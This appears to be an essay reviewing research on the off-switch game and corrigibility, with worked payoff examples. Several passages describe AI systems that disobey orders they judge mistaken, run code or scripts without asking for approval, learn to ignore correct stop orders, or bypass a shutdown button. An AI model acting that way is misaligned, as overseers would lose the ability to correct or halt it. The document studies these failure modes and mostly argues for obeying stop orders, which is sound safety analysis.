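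In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop both assumptions and allow any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. They treat a mistaken person as someone who picks the worse option. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find this counterintuitive and instead model people who struggle to tell similar options apart. They too conclude that a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

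An overseer who confuses only similar options will rarely allow a disaster, so deferring to them is fairly safe. But the assistant in Novi made a mistake about something important, as did the testers who let dangerous commands through. A designer who assumes that people err only on trivial matters will trust them too much on serious ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a robot less certain than its evidence warrants, so that it always defers, makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their model leaves out other ways the robot could learn what people want. If it had one, it might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn, and then decide.

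### Obeying orders or inferring what people want

In the off-switch game, the person only allows or forbids one action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders. The robot can obey each order, or it can use the orders so far to estimate what the person wants and act on that estimate.

If the person always gives the best order, the best possible robot always obeys. If the person makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model does better by sometimes disobeying, because it learns from many orders and can recognise one that doesn't fit. The more error-prone the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the gain takes longer to appear because the robot learns less from each order. In simulations, the robot became less and less obedient, until it followed only the orders that were best.

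All of this assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. Milli and colleagues also tested what happens when it isn't.

A robot can misjudge how often the person makes mistakes. This didn't matter for a robot that picked the preferences under which the orders so far were most likely, because the misjudgment scaled all its estimates equally and left their ranking unchanged. But the robot that is best in theory also uses prior beliefs about what people want, and it gives those beliefs too much weight if it thinks the person is more careless than they are.

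A robot's model can also omit something the person cares about. Suppose a delivery robot's model covers only time and battery charge, and the overseer orders a route that uses more of both because it avoids a crowd. No trade-off between time and charge makes that route the best, so the robot treats the order as a mistake. In the simulations, robots whose models omitted relevant considerations disobeyed too much, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations were too obedient at first, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

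Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many considerations in the robot's model rather than too few. They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how often its model, given that order alone, would have led it to do the same. This should happen nearly every time. If it doesn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, a robot using this rule did better than the original robot when considerations were missing and equally well when none were.

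But ten ordinary orders won't reveal a consideration that matters only once a year. A delivery robot could pass its trial in dry weather without getting an order that depends on knowing about floods.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets both the person and the system hold private information, and shows that even a helpful system with a perfectly rational overseer may then do best by sometimes acting without asking.

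In the main example, a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code it has received is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is worth zero.

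| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for approval. The person can't see the code, so on version 1.0 they face an even chance of +3 or −5 and refuse. On version 2.0 they face an even chance of −1 or +5 and approve. The average over the four combinations is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0. The person approves modern code only on version 2.0, where it gains 5. The average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other policy does as well.

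Because the assistant asks only about modern code, the person can infer from a request that the code is modern. They couldn't infer this if the assistant asked about everything.

Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less, although if the person knows everything the assistant knows, it can always defer without a worse outcome. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but should run one of the two kinds of code without asking when they know the full number.

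Adding a limited means of communication can have the same effect. In this invented example, an agent has one of three scripts to run, and the overseer knows which of three servers the script would run on. All nine combinations are equally likely.

| | Script 1 | Script 2 | Script 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server X | −2 | +4 | +3 |
| Server Y | +4 | −2 | +3 |
| Server Z | −5 | −5 | −1 |

If the agent can't tell which script it has, it should always ask. The overseer approves on servers X and Y and refuses on Z, which gives a total of 10 over the nine combinations.

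If the agent can attach a red or a green label to each request, its best plan is to use red for script 1, which the overseer allows only on Y, and green for script 2, which they allow only on X, and to run script 3 without asking. The total rises to 4 + 4 + 5 = 13, although script 3 now does a little damage on server Z. With a third label, the agent should ask about everything again, and the total is 14.

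Two labels aren't enough for three scripts, so the agent uses them for the two where the overseer's answer matters most. Garber and colleagues prove that in some games a single extra message can change the best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. A designer who replaces a "Yes/No" approval form with a short menu should therefore check that the agent hasn't started skipping approval requests.

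These results rest on four main assumptions: the system and the person share the same goals, the person is rational, asking uses no time or other resources, and there is only one decision. Assuming shared goals makes it look harmless for the system to act alone, because the best policy is then by definition the best for the person. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs may leave out some of what the person wants, perhaps including a wish to stay in control.

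They also consider a person who doesn't work out what a request implies. Giving that person more information can make the result worse, so the system may have a reason to withhold it. This should worry designers more than the file example, because busy overseers are unlikely to consider why they received a request.

### When the system's own model is wrong

A system that weighs its overseer's orders needs an estimate of how good the overseer is, and that estimate may be wrong. If a delivery robot's software labels floods as wet paving, it will count every order to stop at a flood as a false alarm. After ten such orders, all correct, it will have recorded ten errors by the overseer, and the robot will learn to ignore the corrections that this fault makes necessary.

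*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes a related argument about errors in a system's goals. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, a system tries to help a person whose preferences it has to learn. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances. In 10% of systems, a programming error reverses a sign, so the system values the −50 outcome at +54.

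The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so no instructions from the person make the system worth running. An ordinary shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates an expected gain of 54 from continuing.

Carey then supposes that the programmers have hard-coded the system to shut down on command, whatever it calculates. The person orders the safe action, then a shutdown. A sound system earns 1, while a faulty one starts the risky action but has to stop, and earns 0. The average is 0.9.

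The hard-coded stop protects people only if the system can't avoid it. If a route to the risky action bypasses the shutdown button, the faulty system takes it. Carey tried two remedies. Rewarding the system for shutting down made even sound systems shut themselves down. Compensating it for what it would lose by shutting down worked only if bypassing the button left it worse off, and failed if bypassing brought even a slight gain.

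He argues for the hard-coded stop because engineers can check one small piece of software more reliably than they can check everything a system believes about the world and people. This is persuasive because the theorems in favour of a system that uses its own judgement assume that its beliefs are sound, while a stop button is meant for when they aren't.

The discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) includes the reply that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. A hard-coded stop can also contain coding errors, and it works the same whether a toddler or a trained overseer triggers it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate in which Milli and colleagues see a learning system's disobedience as a feature and Carey sees it as a bug. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) stated that no algorithm yet gave systems a reason to accept correction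 across plausible toy examples.

Methods differ in how often and how badly they fail, although the reply is right that none is safe from bad engineering. A stop circuit with one job is easier to test than a model of human preferences. Controlling who can reach the button is a better way to guard against a toddler pressing it than letting the car judge every press, because a car with faulty software may mistake its owner for a toddler.

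### Rules that combine judgement and obedience

A system doesn't have to treat all instructions alike. The table compares four rules in three situations.

| Rule | Overseer wrongly gives permission | Overseer rightly orders a stop, but the system's model is faulty | Overseer wrongly orders a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | It does the harm | It stops | It stops needlessly |
| Follow its own estimate | It can refuse | It may carry on | It can carry on |
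| Obey during a trial, then check the model (Milli and colleagues) | It can refuse only after passing the check | It stops, unless the check missed the fault | It stops needlessly until it passes the check |
| Obey every stop order, but weigh permissions | It can refuse | It stops | It stops needlessly |

The last rule is the best default where stopping is safe. Suppose a system disagrees with a stop order, and obeying would do 1 unit of harm through needless delay if its model is sound, while disobeying would do 100 units if its model is faulty. The system should obey unless the chance of a fault is below about 1%, and it can't establish that using the model that may be faulty.

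The rule does more harm where stops are frequent or disruptive. If overseers wrongly stop 5% of journeys, a fleet that makes 10,000 journeys a day will have 500 needless stops, some of which will block ambulances. The company should then train its overseers better or give them more information. Letting the cars overrule them would prevent the delays, but it would also remove the protection that overseers provide.

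A system should take an irreversible action only if its own estimate supports the action and the overseer permits it. In Austin, a car following this rule would have stayed put if, after the assistant's "No", its software still put the chance of active signals above the threshold. It could have sent the assistant a close-up of the stop arm and asked again, or asked a second assistant without revealing the first answer.

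Requiring both can leave a system stuck when its own estimate is wrong. A car that mistakes a parked van for a stopped school bus could block the street all afternoon, because the van may not drive away as a real bus would. Somebody has to be able to overrule the car, preferably after looking at the van through a different camera or in person.
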